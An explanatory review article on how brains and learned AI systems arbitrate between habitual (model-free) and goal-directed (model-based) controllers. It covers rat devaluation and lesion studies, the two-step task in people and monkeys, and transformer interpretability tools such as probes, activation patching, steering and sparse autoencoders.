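# Arbitration between competing internal controllers in brains and learned AI systems

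## What are internal controllers, and what is arbitration between them?

In neuroscience and machine learning, an internal controller is one of an agent's ways of choosing actions, and arbitration is the process that determines how much each controller influences the next action. The usual example is a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets. An experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it will take no more, then puts it back in front of the lever. One controller, a habit formed over many rewarded presses, favours pressing. Another predicts that pressing will produce a pellet the rat no longer wants, and so favours leaving the lever alone.

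A controller is a process inside an agent that can propose an action or output on its own. In the rat, the habit is one controller and the forecast is another. Arbitration means setting how much each controller influences the output, based on a variable that is not simply the strength of its proposal. A separate component that does this is called an arbitrator, but arbitration does not require one. The same terms apply to artificial systems. For example, a language model's parametric knowledge (what it stores in its weights) may contain one answer to a question while a document the user has pasted in contains another.

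*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the idea of rival controllers to an old dispute between stimulus-response theorists, who held that learning strengthens a connection from a situation to a movement, and the psychologist Edward Tolman, who held that rats form a map of their surroundings and use it to find their way. According to *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010), evidence in rats indicates that both mechanisms exist and adapt at the same time, which leaves open how the brain integrates their outputs.

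### Stored values and forecasts

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it does not. They can test this by feeding a rat until it is full and then seeing whether it presses a lever for food less often. These terms classify behaviour, whereas model-based and model-free control are algorithms that might produce it.

A model-free controller chooses by stored values learned from past reward, without working out consequences. After each action it compares the reward it received, r, with the reward it expected, Q, and moves Q part of the way towards r:

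Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, and the learning rate α fixes how far one trial shifts the value. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 0.6, a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, and α is 0.2. The rat presses and gets a pellet. The error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the new value is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68. Now feed the rat until pellets are worth nothing to it. The stored value is still 0.68, because only another press can change it. One worthless press brings it down to 0.544, and it takes nine to get it below 0.1. (Where reward arrives several steps after the action, the usual method adds the stored value of the next step to r, as a stand-in for the rewards still to come.)

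A model-based controller chooses actions by using a learned model of the task to predict their consequences. If the model gives pressing a 0.9 chance of producing a pellet, then pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the hungry rat and 0.9 × 0 = 0 to the full one, with no further presses needed. Planning takes more computation than using stored values. With two actions available at every step, planning ten steps ahead means evaluating 1,024 branches, whereas a stored value takes one look-up. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. When one route closes, a planner corrects that part of its model and recomputes, while a model-free learner has to relearn its values through experience.

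The model learns from its own training signal, the state prediction error, which measures how unexpected the next situation was under the learned model. A simple version is one minus the probability the model assigned to what happened. If a pellet drops after a press, the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1; if nothing drops, it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. These values don't depend on how hungry the animal is. In *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a free doughnut with the morning coffee is an everyday example of a positive reward prediction error, and arriving to find the coffee shop closed for maintenance is an example of a state prediction error.

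Neuroscientists commonly equate model-based control with goal-directed control and model-free control with habitual control, as *Motivational control of habits* does. This is a hypothesis about mechanism, and it can be wrong in a particular case. For example, a planner with an outdated estimate of the pellets' value would also keep pressing, and would look habitual. Also, not everyone accepts that there are two separate systems. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* uses the name "multicontroller hypothesis" for the view that control passes between a deliberative and a habitual controller according to their relative uncertainty, and describes other proposals in which the controllers form a continuum or a hierarchy.

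### Three ways of combining controllers

In a winner-takes-all scheme, one controller alone determines the action. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes a well-known version in which the agent uses whichever controller has the least uncertain estimate of an action's value. Such schemes differ in when the selection happens. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes two designs. In the first, every system produces a recommendation and a further process picks one to enact. In the second, that process picks a system first and runs only that one. Only the second design saves the effort of planning. In another variant, both systems start at once, and the first to reach a recommendation determines the behaviour unless a quality check overrides it.

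A weighted mixture lets both controllers contribute to every choice. In the notation of *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), with Q1 for the model-based value and Q2 for the model-free one, the combined value of an action is

wQ1 + (1 − w)Q2

where w lies between 0 and 1. Take the full rat, for which pressing has a model-based value of 0 and a model-free value of 0.68, and let both controllers value wandering off at 0.2. With w at 0.5, pressing comes to 0.34 and beats wandering off. With w at 0.8 it comes to 0.136 and loses. A choice rule called softmax then converts combined values into probabilities, so that the better action is likelier but not certain. Setting w to exactly 0 or 1 turns the mixture into a winner-takes-all scheme.

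Delegation combines controllers over time, with one process passing control to another until a stopping rule is met. Reinforcement learning formalizes this as an option, a skill with its own policy (a rule for choosing actions) and its own stopping rule. A planner might start an option for walking to the lever, which then runs without further planning until the rat arrives. A habit can also come first and support planning. Kool and colleagues give the example of a commuter who habitually checks traffic reports before leaving work and uses them to plan a route. In delegation, the timing of the switch matters more than the weight on each process.

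Large neural networks often have a built-in combination scheme. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small learned function called the router chooses among several parallel subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of input.

Controllers can also interact without competing. Dolan and Dayan discuss algorithms in which a model-based system trains a model-free one, for instance by replaying experience while the animal rests. The stored value then already contains the results of planning when the animal acts, so there may be no conflict to arbitrate.

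### Why adding is not arbitrating

A fixed sum of two proposals can look like a choice between them. In the table below, each controller's lead is how much more it values pressing than not pressing. Adding the leads and applying a softmax with a steepness of 3 gives the probability of pressing.

| State of the rat | Habit's lead for pressing | Forecast's lead for pressing | Sum | Probability of pressing |
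|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | +2 | +3 | +5 | over 99% |
| Half full | +2 | −1 | +1 | 95% |
| Full | +2 | −3 | −1 | 5% |

Both controllers count equally in every row. Between the half-full rat and the full rat, the change in the forecast moved the total across zero, and the steep choice rule turned that modest shift into a near-complete reversal. Someone who watched only these two rats would probably conclude, mistakenly, that habit controlled one and planning controlled the other.

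The rat's behaviour can also change when the proposals stay at +2 for the habit and −3 for the forecast and only w changes. With w at 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the rat tends to leave the lever. With w at 0.2, it is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = +1, and the rat tends to press. Since the proposals are the same in both cases, some other variable must have set w. One candidate is reliability, a running estimate of how accurate a controller's recent predictions have been. If the lever has lately produced outcomes the model did not predict, the forecast should count for less, however negative it is. Other candidates include the time and effort that planning takes.

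A w in an equation is therefore not yet evidence of arbitration. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, estimated one w per person, held it constant through the experiment, and said they treated the balance as coming from outside the model. A constant w measures the mix without explaining why it is what it is.

Sripada frames the distinction as two questions: which option is better, and which system is it better to follow? Adding the systems' proposals together can answer only the first question, and only if the proposals share a scale. Suppose a planner values option A at 12 units and option B at 4, while a second system stores no values and just recommends B. The second system provides no number to add to the planner's values, but an agent can still compare the two systems' past accuracy, speed and demands on attention,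 and follow the one that does better overall.

Strength and weight are easy to confuse in data, because a controller with a weak signal and a controller with a low weight both have little effect on behaviour. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) model them separately, with a weight that changes on every trial with the relative reliability of two learning systems, and a fixed ratio for the baseline strength of the systems' signals. The two still overlap somewhat, because three of the four reliability measures they compared come from the value estimates themselves, and so are fairly close to measures of signal strength. The fourth uses the size of the reward prediction error, which records accuracy.

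*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* makes the same distinction between summing and arbitration in the design of cautious agents. An engineer can sum by adding a bonus for controllable situations to the values inside a single controller. The engineer can instead arbitrate, using a running average of recent prediction errors to adjust the influence of a separate fear system. That system produces withdrawal when uncertainty is high and loses influence as the uncertainty resolves.

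### How a transformer builds its output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, the scores for candidate next tokens before they become probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream is the sum of the original vector and every earlier layer's output, and that the heads in a layer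 work independently and add their results to the stream.

On this picture, two components that favour different next words are like the two columns of leads in the table, and the larger contribution prevails without any arbitration. But the architecture does have places where contributions could be weighted. Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads from is separable from what it copies. The model computes attention scores from each context, and those scores scale what the head copies. So if a transformer arbitrates, something has to set the size of the contributions before they are added.

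### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input (say, by whether the document contradicts what the model learned in training), and fits the classifier without changing the network. A linear classifier often works because language models appear to represent features as directions in the space of activations; *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that there is much evidence for this. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this caution to probing in general.

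Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given activation to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, replaces an activation in one run with its counterpart from the other, and measures how much the output changes, typically in a logit. In a common variant, the researcher garbles the subject of a sentence with noise, such as "the Space Needle", then restores clean activations one at a time to find which of them bring back the answer "Seattle". Patching supports causal claims, but those claims are relative to the set-up used. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the choice of prompts, the size of the piece replaced and the measure of behaviour among the factors that affect results.

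Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers usually compute the vector by averaging the residual stream over prompts that elicit a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that elicit its opposite. They then multiply the vector by a number that sets the strength and add it to the residual stream during a new run. If the behaviour changes, the vector has some causal influence on it, but the vector may also contain more than the intended concept. When controllers compete, steering might strengthen one controller's proposal or shift the weight between two proposals, and the change in output could look the same in both cases.

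A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a few active features, many of them interpretable. This small, separate network expands an activation vector into a much longer list, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity in the list, so most entries stay at zero for any given input. The method is meant to separate concepts that share the same neurons and, unlike a probe, doesn't require anyone to name the concepts beforehand. Zhang and colleagues list several faults: some features never activate, broad features can absorb narrower ones, and the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so small errors may accumulate if the model runs on the reconstruction.

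## What do devaluation and lesion experiments show about habits and goals?

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an action is habitual or goal-directed. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes that food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter compares its presses with those of a rat whose food kept its value. If the rat with the devalued food presses less, its pressing is considered goal-directed.

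The last step must take place without food. If the lever still delivered pellets that now disgust the rat, each press would produce a negative reward prediction error, and a model-free controller would learn to stop without forecasting anything. Balleine and Dezfouli report in *Hierarchical Action Control* that heavily trained rats do stop about as quickly as lightly trained ones under those conditions. Pressing without getting food also lowers stored values over time, but equally whether or not the food has lost its appeal. Any difference in pressing between rats that now dislike the food and rats that still like it must therefore come from combining two things learned separately, that this lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad.

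Dolan and Dayan describe a second test, which changes the link between action and food instead of the food's value. If pellets start to arrive equally often with and without a press, a goal-directed animal presses less.

### Which training produces a habit

The amount of training matters most. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) reviews an early experiment with lithium chloride in which rats that had only just learned the task pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had trained far beyond that point kept pressing.

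Habits can also form without long training if the lever delivers food on an interval schedule. On such a schedule, a press earns food only after a varying amount of time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns food sooner. A common explanation is that rats on interval schedules experience only a weak relation between how much they press and how much they eat.

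The same reasoning may explain why animals are less likely to form habits when they have a choice of actions. Dolan and Dayan specify that extended training produces habits when there is a single action and a single outcome. Rats that learn one response for pellets and another for sugar water can stay sensitive to devaluation after long training, perhaps because they keep experiencing which response earns which food.

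Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on how close an action is to the reward. Smith and Graybiel trained rats to run a T-shaped maze and then devalued the rewards at both ends. The rats first stopped drinking the reward, then stopped turning into the arm that the cue indicated, but they still set off down the maze. A single animal can therefore look goal-directed near the reward and habitual far from it within one task, so "habitual" describes a particular response rather than the whole animal.

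### The double dissociation

The rat's medial prefrontal cortex includes the prelimbic cortex and, just beneath it, the infralimbic cortex. Its striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions, includes the dorsomedial striatum towards the midline and the dorsolateral striatum towards the side. Within each pair, damage to one region has the opposite effect on the devaluation test from damage to the other.

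| Damaged region | Pressing after little training | Pressing after training that normally produces a habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goal-directed | Habitual |
| Prelimbic cortex or dorsomedial striatum | Habitual | Habitual |
| Infralimbic cortex or dorsolateral striatum | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

The cortical half of the table is based on a rat experiment that Dolan and Dayan summarise. The experimenters injected a toxin into the prelimbic cortex of 11 rats and the infralimbic cortex of another 11, and gave 10 rats sham surgery. After checking the damage under a microscope, they kept 10 prelimbic, 7 infralimbic and 10 sham rats. Each rat learned to press one lever in one chamber and a different lever in another, for different foods. Pressing one lever earned about 500 rewards over 20 sessions, and pressing the other earned 50 over at most five. Each rat then had an hour's free access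 to one of the foods, and the experimenters tested both levers for 15 minutes each without reward. Two days later they repeated the test with the other food.

When the sham rats were full of the food a lever had earned, they pressed that lever less if it was lightly trained, but not if it was heavily trained. Rats with prelimbic damage did not reduce their pressing on either lever, while rats with infralimbic damage pressed both less. All three groups had learned at similar rates and finished training at about 15 presses a minute on one lever and 8 on the other, so the damage had not simply made some rats worse at pressing. Every group also visited the food tray less after eating its fill, so the insensitivity was specific to lever pressing.

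The result is not overwhelming. Seven rats had infralimbic lesions, and the test of whether the lesions' effect depended on the amount of training only just reached significance (F = 3.5, p < 0.05). Pressing counts as goal-directed when rats press more for the food that is still valuable than for the devalued food. Smith and Graybiel point out that disrupting the infralimbic region widens this gap by making rats press more than usual for the valuable food, without increasing their pressing for the devalued food.

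In the first of two experiments in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, 2004), rats with dorsolateral lesions and sham-operated rats pressed a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which normally produce habits. Some rats then received lithium chloride to make the sugar aversive, and others received harmless saline. The lithium reduced sugar consumption equally in lesioned and sham rats, so both groups had learned that the sugar was bad. When the lever no longer delivered sugar, only the lesioned rats among those given lithium pressed less. The second experiment added rats with dorsomedial lesions to test whether damage elsewhere in the dorsal striatum had the same effect. Again, only the dorsolateral group significantly reduced its pressing.

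Both experiments damaged the brain before training, so it is unclear whether a region is needed to form a habit or to carry one out. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) tested the role of the dorsolateral striatum after training. The experimenters gave neurons there an artificial receptor and silenced them with a drug given 30 minutes before each test. Silencing suppressed habitual responding and restored goal-directed responding, so the region matters for carrying out a habit.

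By contrast, Dolan and Dayan report that lesions of the prelimbic cortex disrupt goal-directed control only if they are made before training. This region seems to be needed for learning what an action leads to, but not for using that knowledge later, so it is unlikely to be what settles each choice.

### Switching a habit off within seconds

Optogenetics gives finer control over timing. Researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then shine light into the brain to silence them for a few seconds. *Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation* (Smith, Virkud and colleagues, 2012) used this method on the infralimbic cortex of rats running a T-maze. A cue indicated which arm to enter, and each arm held a different reward. After long training, the researchers devalued one reward and confirmed that the rats still ran to it on cue. They then silenced the infralimbic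 cortex during runs, each about three seconds long.

The habit broke after an average of three runs, or about nine seconds of silencing, and sometimes during the first run. According to Smith and Graybiel, runs to the devalued reward fell by about half, and the rats kept avoiding it on later days without further silencing. The habit broke so quickly that the rats had almost no time to learn anything new, so they must have retained the knowledge needed to avoid the bad reward, in a usable form, through months of habit-forming practice.

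Over the following weeks, the rats formed a new habit. When the cue sent them to the devalued side, they ran quickly and without hesitation to the good side, although these wrong-way runs earned nothing. Silencing the infralimbic cortex a second time abolished this new habit within about two runs, and the old one came back. The rats now ran to the devalued reward and drank it, even though they still rejected it in their home cages.

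The second round of silencing revived an outdated habit, whereas it should have left the rats goal-directed if the infralimbic cortex simply tipped the balance from goals towards habits. Smith and Graybiel suggest that the region may promote a newer strategy over an older one, whether each is habitual or goal-directed. Other experiments also complicate the label "habit region". *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (Barker, Glen and colleagues, 2018) found that infralimbic neurons in mice carry information about outcomes during goal-directed actions and lose it during habits. Inhibiting the region at each habitual press restored the mice's sensitivity to the link between pressing and food. Yet in the dissertation *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, inactivating the region turned a goal-directed action into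 a habit. It had no effect on a minimally trained response, so the animal's training history seems to determine what the region does.

### Does takeover mean competition?

When damage to one system leaves the other controlling behavior, it suggests that the two were competing. Theorists later used these data to argue that the less uncertain controller takes control, but the lesion results alone can be explained without this rule.

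Adding the two controllers' leads with fixed weights reproduces every result in the table. Suppose that in a sated rat the forecast has a lead of −3 for pressing, and that training raises the habit's lead from +1 to +5. The intact rat's total rises from −2 to +2, so it avoids the lever early in training and presses it later. Without the habit, the total is −3 at both stages, so the rat avoids the lever throughout. Without the forecast, the total is +1 and then +5, so the rat presses throughout. The weight given to each controller never changes in this example. The double dissociation is therefore good evidence for two separable contributions to behaviour, but it does not show whether anything arbitrates between them.

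Balleine and Dezfouli raise a different problem, which affects only half of the table. Experimenters call lever pressing habitual when they detect no effect of devaluing the food. But a rat could also show no effect because it is confused, has forgotten what the lever delivers, or cannot connect that knowledge with what it now wants. Pressing after prelimbic or dorsomedial damage might therefore come from a faulty goal-directed controller rather than a healthy habit. The objection applies less to infralimbic and dorsolateral lesions, because rats with those lesions do respond to devaluation, which a confused rat is unlikely to do.

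Even there, competition is not the only explanation. Habits are fast, so a habitual press may be over before planning finishes. Balleine and Dezfouli note that inactivating the dorsolateral striatum might give the slower process time to act. In that case the outcome would depend on speed, without any comparison of which controller is more reliable.

Two findings suggest that the habitual and goal-directed processes interfere with each other. Dolan and Dayan cite work in which dorsolateral lesions improved learning in complex tasks, as if the habit system had been interfering. And when a lever delivers food that the rat will not eat, intact rats soon stop pressing, but rats with a damaged goal-directed network tend to continue. Balleine and Dezfouli treat this persistence as evidence that goal-directed control inhibits habits. It also challenges the idea that habits run on model-free values,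 because a model-free controller should learn from the bad food without help from the goal-directed system.

Recordings from the maze provide little support for an arbitrator in the infralimbic cortex. Activity there tracked how habitual the rat was over whole sessions, although Smith and Graybiel had expected it to show whether the rat was behaving habitually on each run. They describe the activity as a state that permits habits, which could work like a slowly changing weight but not like a new decision on each run.

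### Habits as sequences that goals select

Balleine and Dezfouli propose that the two kinds of control cooperate hierarchically. In their account, a habit is a sequence of movements that practice has joined into a single unit, and a goal-directed controller chooses whether to start it. A well-trained rat might press the lever, walk to the food tray and put its head in as one such unit. Once the sequence begins, each movement triggers the next without any check on its consequences. This is close to the delegation scheme in which a planner starts an option and waits for it to finish.

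The account explains insensitivity to devaluation by proposing that the controller assigns a value to the whole sequence without looking up the outcomes of the steps inside it. The rat should therefore keep responding if the devalued food is the outcome of an inner step, but stop if it is the outcome of the whole sequence. Experimenters cannot easily tell beforehand where a rat's sequence begins and ends, so the account can fit either result unless someone measures the sequences directly.

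In a study that Balleine and Dezfouli describe, Ostlund and colleagues separated lever presses that led straight into an approach to the food tray from presses that did not. After devaluation, the rats pressed less overall, but the press-and-approach sequences were less sensitive to devaluation than the isolated presses. These sequences also made up a larger share of pressing for the devalued food than for the valued food. Counting only total presses would have missed this difference and suggested a single, uniformly weakened response.

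There is also evidence that even a goal-directed press begins with something like a habit. In another experiment, rats learned two actions in strict alternation, so that the food from the first always came just before the second. The experimenters withheld reward until both responses died out, then delivered one food for free. The rats performed the action that had usually followed that food. If they had treated the food as a goal, they should have repeated the action that earned it. Devaluing the free food did not weaken the effect, so the food was acting as a trigger. In a related experiment, devaluing the food that the triggered action would earn did reduce how vigorously the rats performed it. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a stimulus first selects a possible action, and the value of that action's outcome then determines whether the rat carries it out.

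Neural recordings partly support this account. In Smith and Graybiel's maze, many dorsolateral neurons came to fire mainly at the start and end of a run, as if marking the boundaries of a unit. This pattern appeared while the rats were still goal-directed, and it was stronger on runs where they didn't hesitate at the junction. A similar pattern appeared in the infralimbic cortex only late in training, when behaviour became insensitive to devaluation. So rats can group actions into a sequence well before the sequence becomes a habit by the devaluation test, and some further change must make it insensitive to the outcome's value.

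The infralimbic cortex may contribute to that further step. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), neither prelimbic nor infralimbic lesions altered how well rats learned sequences of actions. If habits are sequences, the rats apparently did not need these cortical regions to assemble them.

### Habits that store no values

A more radical proposal removes reward from habit learning altogether. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits Without Values*, point out a tension in equating habits with model-free control. Psychologists define habits by their indifference to an outcome's value, yet a model-free controller consists of stored values. In their model a habit has only a strength, H, which grows with repetition:

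H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every alternative. If pressing has a strength of 0.68 and the learning rate is 0.2, one more press raises the strength to 0.744, even if the pellet is worthless. With a worthless pellet, the same press would lower a model-free value of 0.68 to 0.544. Reward still affects habits indirectly, because a goal-directed controller first picks rewarding actions, and the actions the animal takes most often then become habits. Their model also includes an arbitrator, which gives goal-directed control more weight when actions strongly affect outcomes. This could explain why interval schedules, where pressing faster earns little extra reward, favour habits.

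Smith and Graybiel note that removing the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum makes behaviour sensitive to devaluation again. This finding seemed to count against the proposal. Dopamine is best known for carrying reward prediction errors, so if habits need it, they would seem to learn from reward.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that could serve a different function. The researchers trained mice to move left or right depending on a sound, and measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. The signal there behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse took and how strongly it already tended to take that action in that situation (a − H in the equation above). The signal shrank as a pairing of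 sound and movement became routine, and it did not depend on the value of the reward. By manipulating it, the researchers showed that it strengthens repeated pairings.

In the study's computational models, this kind of learning could not discover which action earns a reward. A system driven by reward prediction errors had to guide choices first, and then this kind of learning could stabilise them. The result gives value-free habits a plausible biological mechanism. It doesn't yet explain the lever-press data, because the classic lesions were in the dorsolateral striatum and the mice in this study were learning to discriminate sounds.

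### Overtraining in people

The overtraining effect has proved hard to reproduce in people. Dolan and Dayan describe an early success by Tricomi and colleagues, who trained one group briefly and another extensively to respond for food. After the food was devalued, only the briefly trained group responded less. Brain scans of the extensively trained group showed growing activity in the rear of the putamen, a part of the human striatum that corresponds roughly to the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

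Later attempts to produce habits in people through extra training mostly failed. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), including Tricomi, then ran a preregistered study across four laboratories and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect of training may depend on how stressed people felt.

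These failures don't show that people lack habits. A few days in a laboratory is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door, and volunteers who have just learned that a snack no longer counts may be paying unusually close attention. But researchers cannot assume that a well-practised human response is habitual, and extra training does not reliably shift people from goal-directed to habitual control.

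## What does the two-step task show about people and monkeys?

The two-step task is a gambling game that lets researchers estimate, from choices alone, how much a person plans and how much they rely on stored values. It suits human volunteers, who rarely form habits in a few days of practice, because it doesn't require overtraining them or making a food reward less desirable. The chances of winning drift throughout the game, so every trial is a small test of whether the player's first choice reflects the current value of what it leads to.

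Daw and colleagues gave the task to 17 people, who each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. On every trial, the player first chooses between two symbols, here called A and B. A leads to one coloured screen (say, pink) 70% of the time and to another (blue) 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the player picks wins either money or nothing. The 70% and 30% stay fixed, but each of the four second-stage symbols has its own chance of winning, which drifts randomly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning. The players knew from the start that each first symbol led mainly to one colour, but they had to find out which.

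### One rare, rewarded trial

Suppose a player values everything at 0.5, chooses A, lands on blue by a rare transition, picks a symbol there and wins.

A model-free learner credits the win to the choice that came before it, regardless of the route from that choice to the money. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

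A model-based learner credits the win to the blue symbol, whose value rises to 0.6. It then values each first choice by weighting the best symbol on each screen by the chance of getting there, a calculation that Daw (2016) sets out in lecture slides:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

B is the better route to blue, so this learner switches. The two learners also disagree after a rare transition that leads to no reward, but they agree after common transitions.

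| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats |

These are tendencies, because the choice rule is partly random. Researchers can look for them by counting how often players repeat their first choice after each kind of trial, without fitting a learning model. A player looks model-free if only reward affects repetition, and model-based if the effect of reward reverses after rare transitions.

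The alternative is to fit the weighted mixture, in which w is the weight on model-based values. In the example, A's lead over B is 0.10 − 0.14w, so the player leans towards repeating A until w passes about 0.71. This balance point is well above 0.5 because neither first choice reliably leads to blue, which leaves the planner's two values closer together than the model-free values. Equal weighting (w = 0.5) therefore does not make a player equally likely to follow either strategy when they conflict.

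### A mixture in choices and in the striatum

As a group, the 17 players showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and the size of that effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Individually, 14 players showed a clearly positive effect of reward and 10 clearly showed the planning pattern, with 7 showing both. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

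Across the group, the mixture explained choices better than either strategy alone, but the evidence was weaker for individual players. On a standard likelihood test, the mixture beat a purely model-based account for 14 of the 17 players, but beat a purely model-free account for only 5. On a Bayesian comparison, it beat the model-free account for 11.

In the scans, prediction errors that included model-based predictions fitted the signal in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, better than purely model-free ones did. Daw and colleagues had expected the signal to be purely model-free, because theories of dopamine had tied the region to that kind of learning. Players whose choices showed more planning also tended to have more model-based striatal signals, although the relationship was moderate (r² = 0.28).

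This result fits poorly with the idea that two isolated controllers each send a finished proposal to an arbitrator. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the stored values. If so, some of the mixing happens before the controllers compete. They also caution that the scanner measured blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of activity, so the model-based part of the signal may not come from dopamine.

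### Single neurons in monkeys

Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded 661 individual neurons while two macaques performed a version of the task with three levels of juice reward. The level at each second-stage picture stayed the same for five to nine trials before it could change. In simulations, a planner earned about 1.30 units of reward per trial, a model-free learner 1.24 and a random player 1.00, so planning had only a small advantage over model-free learning. Both monkeys mixed the two strategies but relied more on planning.

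The recordings covered two regions of the frontal cortex (the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex) and two parts of the striatum (the caudate and the putamen). The anterior cingulate carried the most information about the task. About 30% of its neurons tracked the model-based value of a first-stage option but not the model-free value, and another 18% tracked both. In the other three regions, between 4% and 8% of neurons tracked both.

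After a common transition, the firing of caudate neurons rose more with the value of the option the monkey had chosen than with the value of the one it had rejected. After a rare transition, this pattern reversed within a fraction of a second, so that firing rose with the value of the rejected option and fell with the value of the chosen one. A learner that ignored transitions should not show this reversal. Neurons in the caudate and putamen also fired more for a large current reward and less if the previous reward had been large, which resembles a reward prediction error. The striatum, and to some extent the caudate itself, therefore carried both a signal that depended on transitions and one like a prediction error.

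Miranda and colleagues link the anterior cingulate to arbitration because it has access to both sets of values. A region needs that access to compare two controllers, but it could hold both values without setting the weight on either. During peer review, Miranda and colleagues agreed that recordings cannot show which signals drive behaviour, and that extensive training before the recordings may have pushed the monkeys towards planning. They themselves also raise the possibility that a model-free learner with a sophisticated description of its situation produced some of the signals that look model-based.

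### Why people differ

In *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026) scanned 179 people, roughly ten times as many as in the original study, while they played a variant of the task. Model-based value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, were strong in people who planned and weak in those who did not. Model-free signals appeared even in people whose choices showed no model-free influence.

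If that is right, the brain may keep computing stored values that have little effect on what the person does. Something downstream could be reducing their weight, but the signals could also serve some purpose other than choice.

The people who did not plan also had impaired state prediction errors, which train the model, in two brain regions associated with those signals. Ding and colleagues infer that these people may have had trouble building an accurate model. A low w might then reflect poor forecasts rather than an arbitrator reducing the weight given to good ones.

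### When a wrong model passes for a mixture

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparent model-free influence comes from people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task. They explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they reached this view by accident. While using a two-step task to study habits, they found negative effects of reward that neither kind of learning predicts, and concluded that the players had misunderstood the task. So they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story in which each event, such as a magic-carpet flight to one of two mountains, had a physical cause. They expected this to reduce confusion, but were surprised that, on average, the signs of model-free learning also disappeared.

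A planner with a mistaken model of the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free control. For example, a player might believe that the first symbol affects their luck on the second screen. After choosing A, landing on blue and winning, this player concludes that A is lucky and chooses it again. The choice is model-based by definition, because the player worked out its consequences from a model, but the standard analysis counts the repeat as model-free. If the player also knows which colour each symbol usually leads to, other choices will look like planning, and the fitted w will fall in between. Hare and Feher da Silva simulated purely model-based agents with inaccurate models, and the standard analysis misclassified them as mixtures. They also found evidence that many real participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

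Other work also indicates that understanding the task matters a great deal. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) conclude that explicit knowledge of the task's structure is the main influence on whether people act in a model-based way (*Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*). The reanalysis in *Active inference and the two-step task* included the two data sets with story instructions, and in those it also found comparatively small effects of reward and strong signs of planning.

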